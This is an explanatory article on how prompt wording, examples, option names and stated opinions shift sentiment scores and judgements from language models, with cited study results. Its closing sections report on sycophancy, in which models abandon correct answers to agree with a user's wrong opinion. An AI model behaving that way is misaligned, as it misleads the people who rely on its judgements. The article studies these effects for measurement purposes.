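# How Prompt Wording and Examples Bias Sentiment Scores from Language Models

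## How a language model scores sentiment, and what counts as framing bias

Sentiment analysis measures how favourable the tone of a text is. The result, a sentiment score, is either a label (positive, neutral or negative) or a number on a scale. Polarity is the direction of the score, positive or negative. Older programs counted approving and disapproving words from lists, or used classifiers trained on thousands of hand-labelled sentences. Many people now use a large language model instead, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They write an instruction in ordinary English, paste in the text and read the answer. The prompt is everything sent to the model, including the instruction.

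A prompt's wording can raise or lower sentiment scores regardless of what the texts say. This matters to social scientists, who increasingly use models for labelling that students and experts used to do. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on this practice, with sentiment analysis among the tasks. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 did not address validating the model. Models are also used to score sentiment in finance. In *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025), Vamvourellis and Mehta, both at the asset manager BlackRock, tested OpenAI models on sentences from financial news.

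Researchers also use sentiment scores to audit the models themselves. In *BIPOLAR*, Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025) had five models score mirrored statements about Russia and Ukraine, and took a gap between the two sets of scores as a sign of bias in the model. An auditor who uses this method needs to know how much of the gap comes from the prompt, because *DeFrame* (2026) reports that the bias measured in models changes substantially between positively and negatively framed questions.

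### From the prompt to the score

Here is a complete scoring prompt. The reviews and their labels come from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), an early study of OpenAI's GPT-3. The two-line instruction at the top has been added and is the kind most people would write today.

```
Classify the sentiment of each film review.
Answer with one word, Positive or Negative.

Input: Subpar acting.
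Sentiment: Negative

Input: Beautiful film.
Sentiment: Positive

Input: Amazing.
Sentiment:
```

The second line of the instruction specifies the answer format. Two in-context examples follow, which are labeled texts that show the model the task (few-shot prompting). The text to score is "Amazing." and the prompt ends where the label for that text belongs.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Suppose that after the final "Sentiment:" the model gives 0.60 to "Positive" and 0.20 to "Negative", and spreads the remaining 0.20 over everything else. Zhao and colleagues ignore everything else and rescale the two label words so that they sum to one:

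$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.20} = 0.75$$

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, a score of 0.75 gets the label "Positive". Someone who sees only the model's written answer can't tell whether the score was 0.75 or 0.99.

Numerical scores work the same way, except that the tokens are digits. The plain prompt in *BIPOLAR* is an instruction to rate the sentiment of the whole text from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive), with no justification. The scorer can use the number the model writes. On a short scale such as 1 to 5, the scorer can get a finer score by weighting each digit by its probability and adding the results, so a probability of 0.7 for "4" and 0.3 for "5" gives a score of 4.3. Written numbers tend to be coarser than the scale allows. Filip and colleagues noticed that their models mostly answered in multiples of five without being told to.

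Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the label then depends on that reasoning too, because the model's own words have become part of the sequence. Vamvourellis and Mehta compared labeling with and without a written explanation first, using sentences on which all human annotators agreed. They measured macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and counts the three labels equally (1 is perfect). GPT-4o scored 0.895 when it gave the label immediately and 0.841 when it wrote a short explanation first. GPT-4.1 dropped from 0.890 to 0.776 when it explained first. These models are one to two years old, and newer ones may well behave differently.

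The probabilities a language model gives to "Positive" and "Negative" depend on the whole prompt, including the wording and examples around the text being scored. Zhao and colleagues showed this by replacing the text "Amazing." with "N/A", a content-free input, which has no sentiment and should score 50% positive. GPT-3 scored it 61.8% positive. The prompt had one positive and one negative example, so the skew didn't come from majority label bias, the pull toward whichever label is more common among the examples. With another of their sentiment prompts, GPT-3 gave "Positive" such high probabilities that a cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off to 0.68, with no change to the model or prompt, classified 94% of the validation reviews correctly. GPT-3 could therefore tell good reviews from bad ones well, but the prompt and the model's own biases had shifted its scores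 toward "Positive".

Even a minimal prompt influences the score. Removing the examples leaves the instruction, and removing the instruction still leaves the label words, some of which are more common than others in the text the model learned from. Earlier messages also have an influence. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, made 75,898 calls to 11 models and found that judgements moved toward the polarity of the verdicts already in the conversation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) concludes that an LLM judge (a model that grades or classifies other texts) is the model and the prompt together. Because every prompt has some influence, anyone measuring a prompt's influence has to compare it with another prompt.

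### The directional shift

The comparison needs paired prompts, two prompts that differ in one framing element only and run on the same texts. One of them serves as the reference. It is customary to call it neutral, which should mean "as plain as we could make it" and nothing stronger. For $n$ texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the directional shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[P(\text{positive}\mid \text{framed prompt}, x_i) - P(\text{positive}\mid \text{neutral prompt}, x_i)\Big]$$

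If the model returns only labels, the share of texts labeled "positive" replaces the average probability. For example, if the neutral prompt yields 104 positive labels on 200 reviews and the framed prompt yields 122, the shares are 52% and 61%, and the shift is +9 percentage points.

Measuring framing bias by changes in labels can give a different result from measuring it by changes in probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.5, a framing that raises a review's probability of being positive from 0.48 to 0.52 changes its label, but one that raises it from 0.55 to 0.90 does not. The number of changed labels therefore depends heavily on how many texts are near the cut-off, so probabilities are better to report when the model's provider makes them available.

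For numerical scores, the shift is the difference between mean scores. Filip and colleagues compute it by subtracting each statement's score under the plain prompt from its score under an altered one, then averaging the results. One altered prompt opened with a neutral paragraph of background on the war in Ukraine. Scores fell for almost every model and every type of statement, about either country. Filip and colleagues had predicted this because the war has negative connotations. The drop is still a bias, because the models were asked to score the tone of the statements, which hadn't changed.

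Framing bias is a systematic shift in scores toward one answer, caused by a part of the prompt that should not affect the judgement. The name comes from psychology, where the framing effect is a change in people's choices when the same problem is worded differently, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1981. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. For instance, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) compares a model's ratings when the prompt states a percentage with its ratings when the prompt states the complement.

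$\Delta$ does not show which of the two prompts gives more accurate scores. Finding out requires gold labels, which are human judgements used as the reference.

### Changes that have no direction

Prompt sensitivity is any change in a model's output when the prompt is reworded. Framing bias is the part of that change that shifts scores in one direction. If a reworded prompt turns ten reviews from negative to positive and ten others from positive to negative, twenty labels have changed, but the net shift is zero, so there is prompt sensitivity without framing bias.

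Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, distinguish inconsistent answers from an overall lean in one direction. They gave 14 LLM judges pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a response is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. The tasks were truthfulness, jailbreak detection, toxicity and grammar, but the same distinction applies to sentiment scoring. A judge that answers yes to both questions, or no to both, has contradicted itself. Hwang and colleagues count these contradictions and separately measure how far a judge leans toward yes or no overall. The small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B contradicted itself on 47.7% of pairs, averaged over the tasks, but leaned only 0.2 points. The 3-billion-parameter version contradicted itself on 59.5% and leaned 18.2 points toward no.

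A judge that leans toward yes labels more texts toxic when asked "toxic?" than when asked "non-toxic?". If it answers yes to the first question for a share $y_1$ of the texts and to the second for a share $y_2$, it labels $y_1$ of them toxic under the first wording and $1 - y_2$ under the second, a shift of $y_1 + y_2 - 1$. A judge that never contradicts itself says yes exactly half the time over both questions, so its shift is zero. Each percentage point by which the overall share of yes answers exceeds half adds two percentage points of shift.

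Scores also differ between runs of the same prompt, usually because of temperature, a setting that controls how the model picks a token from its probabilities. Above zero, it draws at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. At zero, it should always take the likeliest token, but the output can still vary because computer arithmetic rounds, the rounding depends on the order of operations, and the order depends on what else the chip is processing. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. A one-word label leaves much less room for such differences than a long completion does. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 vary noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly move. In sentiment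 scoring, the noise therefore falls mostly on ambiguous texts, whose labels a slight framing can also change.

A second drawback of temperature zero is that it can change the expected score. *GYROval* cites a calculation by Miller for a true/false test, in which lowering the temperature from one to zero raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. The score changes because always choosing the likelier answer in effect rounds every probability above one half up to one.

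Some apparent wording effects are noise, because a model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with statements expressing stereotypes, at temperature zero. Across five equivalent phrasings of the question, 17.1% of the answers changed at least once. More calls give an answer more chances to change, so the paper also compared three phrasings with three identical calls on the same items. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different phrasings and 6.3% with identical ones, so repeating the prompt produced changes 60% as often as rewording it. The proportions may differ for sentiment, but a study that reports flipped labels without repeating the identical prompt can't establish how many of the flips the wording caused.

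### When a different score is the right one

A difference in scores is evidence of bias only if both prompts pose the same question. We have assumed so far that they do, but often they don't.

*EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) illustrates the difference between a writer's emotion and a reader's with the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final". The journalist may have felt nothing in particular, while readers in Rome and Paris will have strong and opposite feelings. Buechel and Hahn had people rate some 10,000 sentences twice, once for the writer's emotion and once for the emotion an average reader would have, and the reader ratings were further from neutral. Neither set of ratings is a biased version of the other. *Sentiment Analysis in the News* (2013) reached a similar position after labelling newspaper text, which required keeping author, reader and text separate.

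This matters most in practice for financial text. *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (Malo, Takala and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Financial PhraseBank, a set of about 5,000 sentences that is still a standard test. Its 16 annotators were told to judge only whether the news might move the share price up or down, and any other sentiment counted as neutral. A sentence with a warm tone but no bearing on the share price is therefore neutral in the PhraseBank, and a model that labels it positive may have read the tone correctly but answered a different question. Similarly, if a researcher changes the prompt from "What is the author's mood?" to "Is this good news for investors?" and the average score drops, the directional shift formula measures the difference between two separate quantities, the author's mood and how good the news is for investors.

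A difference in scores between two prompts counts as framing bias only if both prompts ask for the same quantity. One practical check is whether a careful human annotator who saw both prompts would be making a mistake by answering them differently. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that, for moral questions, different answers to two paraphrases don't show a failure if the paraphrases allow different readings. This is why Hwang and colleagues chose pairs of opposites, where logic determines how the answers must relate.

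Some cases are hard to classify. Filip and colleagues also told their models to answer as a citizen of Ukraine or of Russia, and every model gave far lower scores to positive statements about Russia when it answered as a Ukrainian. This drop is framing bias if the score was meant to measure the statement's tone, to which citizenship is irrelevant, but it is roughly the intended result if the score was meant to simulate a Ukrainian reader. The prompt alone doesn't show which was intended, so researchers have to write down beforehand what the score is meant to measure. Goal-aware prompts, which tell the model what the score is for, raise the same problem, because the disclosure may change what is being measured or only bias the measurement.

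The literature uses "framing" for slant in the text being scored as well as slant in the prompt. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) built the WildFrame dataset by taking 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews, half positive and half negative, and having GPT-4 add a clause of the opposite sentiment to each. Five people and eleven models judged every altered statement. The models' label changes correlated with those of the human annotators, and within OpenAI's series the correlation ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3.5 to 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. People and nearly all the models changed their labels more often when a positive clause was added to a negative statement than when a negative clause was added to a positive one.

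A score that changes when a review goes from "I love it!" to "I love it! But it's too expensive" does not show framing bias in the sense used here, because the text itself has changed and a good scorer should take the second sentence into account. WildFrame can show where a model and human annotators weigh the parts of a review differently. For this review, all the annotators kept the positive label, treating the price as a caveat, while GPT-5-mini switched to negative. If this is an error, it comes from how the model interprets the review, and a more neutral prompt would not obviously fix it.

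## The wording of the question and of the answer options

The simplest way to reword a yes-or-no question is to negate it. Hwang and colleagues did this by asking their 14 LLM judges pairs of opposite questions about 3,300 items: 1,000 answers to check for truth, 300 responses to check for jailbreaks (usable help toward a forbidden goal), 1,000 comments to check for toxicity and 1,000 sentences to check for grammar. The researchers told each judge to think step by step and write a one-sentence rationale before answering.

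Each item produces one of four pairs of answers. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of items that get yes both times and $p_{00}$ the share that get no both times. The remaining items get one yes and one no, with $p_{10}$ for a yes to the affirmative question and $p_{01}$ for a yes to the negated one. Inconsistency is the share of contradictory pairs, $p_{11} + p_{00}$. Acquiescence, a term from survey research, is the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Hwang and colleagues measure it as the share of yes answers over both wordings, minus one half:

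$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_{10} + p_{01}) + p_{11} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{11} - p_{00})$$

The equality holds because the four shares sum to one. A positive value means a lean toward yes, and a negative value a lean toward no.

The directional shift is twice the acquiescence, or $p_{11} - p_{00}$, by the calculation in the previous section. Inconsistency is the sum of the two kinds of contradiction and the shift is their difference, so the shift can't be larger than the inconsistency. If a judge gives contradictory answers on 2% of comments, negating the question can't move the share of toxic labels by more than two percentage points.

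Here are six of the 14 judges. The last column doubles the acquiescence that Hwang and colleagues report.

| Judge | Inconsistency, average of four tasks | Inconsistency, toxicity only | Acquiescence (points) | Implied shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.69% | 3.20% | −0.83 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.77% | 2.10% | −1.38 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.89% | 3.20% | +2.41 | +4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.42% | 70.90% | −3.53 | −7.1 |
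| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.51% | 44.94% | −18.22 | −36.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.29% | 34.18% | +0.19 | +0.4 |

Every judge gave contradictory answers on some items when the wording changed, and GPT-5-mini did so least, on 5.69% of items. Random variation explains little of this, because when Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts, its answers disagreed on only 0.8% of items, even though three runs give more chances to disagree than two wordings do. But most of the changes had no consistent direction, and the implied shift is under two points for GPT-5-mini and under three for GPT-5.

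Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on two thirds of the pairs, while flipping a coin would produce contradictions on half. On grammar the figure was 91.55%, so the model nearly always gave the same answer whether the question said "correct" or "incorrect". Its acquiescence is nevertheless close to zero, and well within sampling error, which is about 0.7 points for a model this inconsistent. But this is an average over four tasks, which can hide a strong lean toward yes on one task and a strong lean toward no on another.

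The lean toward yes or no varies with both the task and the model family. After subtracting each model's overall lean, Hwang and colleagues found that models tended toward yes on questions about grammar and toxicity, and toward no on questions about truthfulness and jailbreaks. All four of Meta's Llama models leaned toward yes, by 0.19 to 2.41 points, and all four OpenAI models leaned toward no, by 0.57 to 1.38 points. Alibaba's Qwen models went both ways. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the families' training explains the pattern. The pattern is a reason to check a judge's lean, but with four models in a family and leans of a point or two, it is a poor basis for predicting that lean.

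Having the judge reason first did not prevent contradictions. In one jailbreak item, the goal was a plan to steal from a charity. GPT-5 answered no when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, reasoning that it was too vague. It also answered no when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, reasoning that it described a specific tactic. Each rationale looks reasonable alone, so someone who read only one would have no reason to suspect the wording.

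### What carries over to sentiment

None of the four tasks is sentiment scoring, and the percentages don't carry over from one task to another. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, contradicted itself on 4.3% of the grammar items and 70.9% of the toxicity items. Toxicity is the closest of the four to sentiment, since it also concerns the tone of a text. The OpenAI judges contradicted themselves on 2.1% to 5.5% of the toxicity comments. If those rates held for sentiment, negating the question could change the share of positive labels by five or six points at most, and probably by less.

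A language model biased toward answering yes will find too many positive reviews when the prompt asks "Is this review positive?" and too many negative ones when it asks "Is this review negative?" The same model can therefore make a product look more or less popular depending on which question the researcher wrote. Asking both questions and averaging the results cancels this bias.

Unlike "grammatical" and "ungrammatical", "positive" and "negative" are not strict opposites. "The package arrived on Tuesday" is neither, so a judge that answers no to both questions may be right both times. To apply Hwang and colleagues' test to sentiment, a researcher would have to exclude neutral texts or use the exact negation, "Is this review not positive?" But in everyday English, calling a review "not positive" usually implies that it is negative, so a person might fairly answer no to both "Is it positive?"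 and "Is it not positive?" for a lukewarm review.

Most sentiment prompts list the labels and ask the model to choose one instead of asking a yes-or-no question, so the model has no proposition to agree with. The wording can still matter, as a large test on political comments showed.

### Ten prompts for the same 100,000 comments

Cuellar, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Trusting CHATGPT*, tested the hypothesis that subtle changes to a prompt do not significantly affect sentiment labels. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 100,000 Spanish comments about four Latin American presidents. The model labeled every comment positive, negative or neutral ten times, each time with a different prompt. The prompts differed in vocabulary and syntax, and some lacked grammatical structure.

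The results did not support the hypothesis. Chi-square tests, which compare how often each answer occurred, showed significant differences between most of the prompts. The one exception involved prompts with similar linguistic structures.

This is direct evidence about sentiment, on a far larger scale than most studies of prompt wording. Its practical importance depends on the size of the differences, which a chi-square test doesn't measure. With 100,000 comments per prompt, the test detects very small differences. If the model labels 50% of the comments negative under one prompt, labeling about 50.5% negative under another is enough for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test can also miss a good deal of prompt sensitivity, because labels that flip in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The net change it detects is closer to framing bias.

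Some of that change may be unrelated to polarity. GPT-4o mini sometimes mixed two categories, added an unrequested explanation or answered in a language other than Spanish, and hallucinations became more frequent when the prompt lacked grammatical structure. If a researcher drops such answers or counts them as neutral, the shares of positive and negative comments change even if the model's interpretation of the comments does not. Anyone comparing prompts should therefore count unusable answers separately before calculating a shift.

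### Option names and letters

In some prompts, the labels are lettered options, such as "A. positive, B. negative", and the model answers with a letter. The scorer then compares the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". If the model gives one letter extra probability for reasons unrelated to the text, the score is biased toward that letter's label.

A made-up example shows how much the names of the options could matter. Suppose half the texts are positive and the model always chooses one of the two labels. With the options named A and B, it labels every positive text correctly but only 20% of the negative ones. With the options renamed, it labels 75% of the positive texts and 95% of the negative ones correctly. The model then labels 90% of all texts positive with the first names (every positive text, plus 80% of the negative ones) and 40% with the second. Renaming the options therefore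 shifts the positive share by 50 points, although the texts and the meanings of the labels stay the same.

In this example, the new names raise overall accuracy from 60% to 85% but do not eliminate bias. The first set of names overstates the positive share by 40 points, and the second understates it by 10. A researcher who chose the second set for its higher accuracy might not notice its smaller bias toward negative without calculating accuracy separately for positive and negative texts.

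A real model's bias toward a letter may be much weaker than this, but it is easy to check for by swapping the letters, running the same texts again and seeing whether each text keeps its sentiment label.

### Instructions that put one label in the foreground

A prompt can list every label fairly and still draw attention to one of them. An ordinary prompt such as "Look for complaints in these reviews, then label each one positive, neutral or negative" draws attention to the negative label. It does so without stating an expected answer, unlike a prompt that includes the user's opinion or an earlier score.

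Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, measured this kind of effect on natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They used a plain prompt and three versions that each emphasised one label. The contradiction version included the instruction to "focus on whether the premise contains information that makes the hypothesis false." All four prompts then listed the same three labels with the same definitions, so the correct answer never changed.

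They report two measures that keep instability apart from direction. FrameSens, short for frame sensitivity, is the share of items whose label differs between at least two of the four prompts:

$$\text{FrameSens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\text{some two prompts give item } i \text{ different labels}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. BiasShift is the change in how often the model chooses a label $c$ when the prompt emphasises that label:

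$$\text{BiasShift}_c = P(\text{label} = c \mid \text{prompt emphasising } c) - P(\text{label} = c \mid \text{plain prompt})$$

BiasShift is the directional shift for a single label. A model can have a high FrameSens and a BiasShift of zero if its labels change often but with no net movement toward the label in the foreground. Kim and colleagues tested three small open models:

| Model | FrameSens | BiasShift, entailment | BiasShift, contradiction | BiasShift, neutral |
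|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 57.0% | +23.8 points | +13.4 points | +26.6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 35.0% | −4.6 points | +10.4 points | +23.6 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.4% | +0.2 points | +8.0 points | +16.2 points |

Eight of the nine shifts go toward the emphasised label, although one is too small to matter. The exception is Mistral, which predicted entailment slightly less often when the prompt emphasised it. Mistral had little room to predict entailment more often. Under the plain prompt, it already identified 91% of the true entailments but only 19% of the true contradictions, so it was presumably predicting entailment too often.

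"Neutral" shifted the most in all three models, under a prompt that instructed the model to focus on whether the premise leaves the hypothesis undetermined. Sentiment prompts often include similar instructions, such as advice to choose neutral when the tone is unclear. The shift of 16 to 27 points can't be assumed to apply to sentiment, where "neutral" means a lack of tone rather than a lack of information, but the effect of such instructions is an obvious thing to test with paired prompts.

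Accuracy can stay nearly the same despite these shifts, so a researcher who compares only accuracy may miss them. Qwen3 was right on 85.8% of items under the plain prompt and 86.4% under the contradiction prompt. However, the share of true contradictions it correctly identified rose from 80.7% to 97.0%, while the share of true entailments it correctly identified fell from 87.4% to 77.8%. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy, but the model chose "contradiction" eight percentage points more often.

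The model's task under these prompts was to choose the correct label out of three, and where it looks first has no bearing on which label is correct. The instruction to focus on contradictions therefore doesn't justify finding more of them. It would if the task had been to list possible contradictions for someone to review.

### How much comes from vague prompts?

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that studies of prompt sensitivity often use very bare prompts, which may exaggerate the problem. They tested this partly on sentiment, with data that included SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, roughly half positive and half negative. They compared ten minimal prompts, which place an unfinished sentence such as "All in all, the film was" after the review, with ten instruction prompts,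 which state the task and list the two labels. They took or adapted the prompts from earlier studies and had GPT-4o generate more where they found too few.

After a minimal prompt, the model is not especially likely to continue with "positive" or "negative". It could just as well write "a delight" or "too long". The scorer still compares the two label words' probabilities, which are often tiny. Pecher and colleagues argue that labels based on such small probabilities are close to random and therefore change with the wording.

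Pecher and colleagues' results support part of the argument. With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, instruction prompts raised average accuracy on SST-2 from 69.2% to 85.4% and reduced the standard deviation across the ten prompts from 7.3 to 4.3 points. But with the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, instruction prompts lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 77.6% and raised the standard deviation from 5.1 to 11.9 points. Pecher and colleagues conclude that instructions often help but can't solve the problem alone. Combining worked examples in the prompt with models trained to follow instructions helped more reliably.

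These figures concern how much accuracy varies, which is a matter of prompt sensitivity. For framing bias, it matters more which label the probabilities favour. Pecher and colleagues report the average probability of each label word, and rescaling the two averages to sum to one gives the lean:

| Model | Probability of either label word, minimal → instruction | Positive share of that probability, minimal → instruction |
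|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 2.5% → 52.6% | 75% → 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.2% → 69.5% | 65% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.8% → 39.2% | 55% → 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 1.7% → 23.8% | 62% → 59% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.2% → 3.9% | 70% → 46% |
| Llama 2 13B, instruction-tuned | 1.9% → 7.8% | 80% → 33% |

About half the sentences are positive, so a positive share far from 50% suggests a lean, though averages over many texts and prompts are only a rough guide. Under minimal prompts, all six models leaned toward "positive". Adding instructions made the label words much more likely in every case, as the underspecification argument predicts. But the effect on the lean varied, so specifying the task fully doesn't guarantee a neutral prompt. Llama 3.1 ended up near the middle, Llama 3.2 barely moved, and the instruction-tuned Llama 2 went from leaning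 strongly toward "positive" to leaning strongly toward "negative".

A model can show no sensitivity to prompt wording by the usual measure, the spread of accuracy across prompts, and still be useless as a classifier. Pecher and colleagues also tried padding the prompts with a long run of placeholder tokens, a technique from earlier work. The base version of Llama 3.2 then scored exactly 50.92% on SST-2 with each of the ten minimal prompts and each of the ten instruction prompts. In another condition, where they wrapped the minimal prompts in the markers of a chat format, the instruction-tuned Llama 2 scored exactly 49.08% every time. The two figures sum to 100%, so one model probably labeled every sentence positive and the other labeled every sentence negative.

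All ten instruction prompts list "negative" before "positive". If that order pushes a model toward one label, it pushes in the same direction under all ten, so agreement among them cannot rule out this bias. The same applies to the label words, which never change. A researcher who is worried about option order has to reverse it deliberately.

Pecher and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. Classifiers trained on the middle layers predicted the right label nearly as well under minimal prompts as under instructions. Performance fell in the last layers, which prepare the output, though for Llama 2 it fell earlier. So the models had mostly encoded a review's sentiment even when the prompt's wording failed to elicit the right label. This fits the earlier finding on GPT-3, where Zhao and colleagues got accurate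 labels from a lopsided prompt by moving the cut-off.

These Llama models are all small and at least two years old, and current models follow plain instructions far more reliably. Underspecification is also a weaker explanation today because few people now prompt with half-finished sentences. Specificity still seems to matter in other tasks. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions built from 220 decision scenarios and found answers consistent with human biases, including framing, in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Model size and prompt specificity both made a significant difference. The study tested decisions, not sentiment scores, but the result suggests that detail in a prompt can reduce actual bias as well as noise.

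### Favourable and unfavourable descriptions of the same facts

The kind of detail matters, however. *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, tested nine OpenAI models on ten investment scenarios, using 900 prompts per model. The prompts framed the same financial information either positively or negatively. In an example from EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), the same year's figures appeared as either 77% client retention or 23% churn.

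Framing affected scores most strongly and consistently in evaluations of client retention and drawdown performance (how far an investment fell from its peak). Its effects were weaker or less consistent in the other scenarios, which included credit defaults, concentration risk, stress testing and portfolio performance. The models were the same throughout, so the size of the effect depends on the subject as well as the model. A prompt that shows little bias on one type of text may therefore still bias scores on another.

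CFA Institute also tried to reduce the effect. Adding a definition of framing bias to the prompt did little, even though it made the prompt more specific. Presenting both the positive and the negative side of the information worked best. A separate model that detected and rewrote slanted prompts helped in most cases, but less than a person did. Unlike the balanced version, the definition left the slanted description unchanged. This is a second limit on the underspecification argument, since more instructions don't necessarily counteract a slant elsewhere in the prompt.

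Other companies' models seem to behave similarly. Auburn University's *Testing how AI makes investment related decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 48 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 25 investment questions. They found framing effects and other biases seen in human investors, such as loss aversion.

Neither investment study measured sentiment, and what counts as an error depends on whether a model is rating sentiment or performance. A client-retention rate of 77% is equivalent to a churn rate of 23%, so a model that rates the firm's performance differently depending on which figure it is given is wrong. But "23% of clients left last year" has a gloomier tone than "77% of clients stayed", so a sentiment scorer that gives it a lower score may be correct. As with the statements that Lior and colleagues altered, the framing is in the text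 being evaluated, not in the question about it. A financial firm therefore needs to decide whether it wants to know how a report sounds or how the business is doing. Using a sentiment score to judge how the business is doing will favor companies that describe their losses in positive terms.

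## An expected answer placed in the prompt: opinions, source cues and earlier scores

A prompt can suggest an answer to its own question. Some prompts state the answer outright, as in "I think this review is negative. What is its sentiment?" Others hint at it by naming the political party behind a statement, or include a score from an earlier round of labeling. In each case the text being scored stays the same, but the added information can push the model toward one label, whether or not it is good evidence for that label.

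### The user's own opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the view its user has expressed. Researchers mostly attribute this to training on human feedback, because the people rating a model's answers may reward agreement over accuracy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that when users stated a wrong belief without any argument for it, models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% depending on the model. Whether users claimed to be beginners or advanced changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model.

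In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) compared 21 ways of stating an opinion. They gave 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, about 42,600 factual questions, each with one short correct answer. They asked each question with no opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. The most influential wording presented the opinion as shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this wording cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 16 points. An opinion the user was "not very sure" about had the least influence. As in the earlier study, the user's claimed expertise hardly mattered.

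The effect of "we" may be partly an artefact, because "What do we think?" can be read as asking for the group's opinion. The prompt has just stated that opinion, so X is arguably a correct reply. Seo and colleagues raise a similar concern, that the wording may turn the task into continuing a scenario.

Averaged over models and topics, a wrong opinion turned about a fifth of correct answers into wrong ones, and a correct opinion fixed about half of the wrong ones. Larger models gave up correct answers less often. Opinions had more influence on difficult questions and on questions that asked for a category. When the prompt included a wrong opinion about "What sort of creature is the water moccasin?", 84% of responses switched from correct to incorrect. The wrong opinions on such questions were sometimes nearly right, naming a broader or narrower category than the correct one. Similarly, a lukewarm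 review could reasonably be labeled neutral or negative, so the user's opinion may well decide the label.

### Deference or reasonable updating?

If a colleague who has read a review tells you it is negative, you have some reason to believe it. A model that moves toward the user's opinion may be treating it as evidence in the same way. Suppose a model gives a review a 60% chance of being negative, and the user, who is right 80% of the time about positive and negative reviews alike, calls it negative. If the user's errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule gives

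$$P(\text{negative} \mid \text{user's opinion}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.86$$

A jump from 60% to 86% therefore need not involve any sycophancy. In practice, though, the user and the model have read the same review and may misread it in the same way, so the justified jump is probably smaller.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separated deference to the user from updating on evidence by changing who held the opinion. Models estimated the probability of an outcome when the prompt contained no opinion, when somebody with a common first name believed the outcome would occur, and when "I" believed it. An opinion is about equally good evidence whether it comes from the user or from a stranger, so any extra movement toward the user's opinion is a sign of sycophancy.

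The tasks were to predict how conversations would end, judge whether actions were moral, and judge whether they were culturally acceptable. Atwell and colleagues measured movement in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The table below converts each model's average movement into probabilities, for an outcome that the model would give 50% if the prompt contained no opinion.

| Model | A third party believes it | The user believes it |
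|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 3B moved toward the user's opinion by 10 and 13 points, respectively. GPT-4o mini moved nearly as far toward a third party's opinion, while the Llama model moved only toward the user's. Without the third-party condition, both models would have appeared sycophantic, which would have been mostly wrong for GPT-4o mini. However, Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning only one third party's opinion may itself suggest which way the user leans, so the third-party results could also include some sycophancy.

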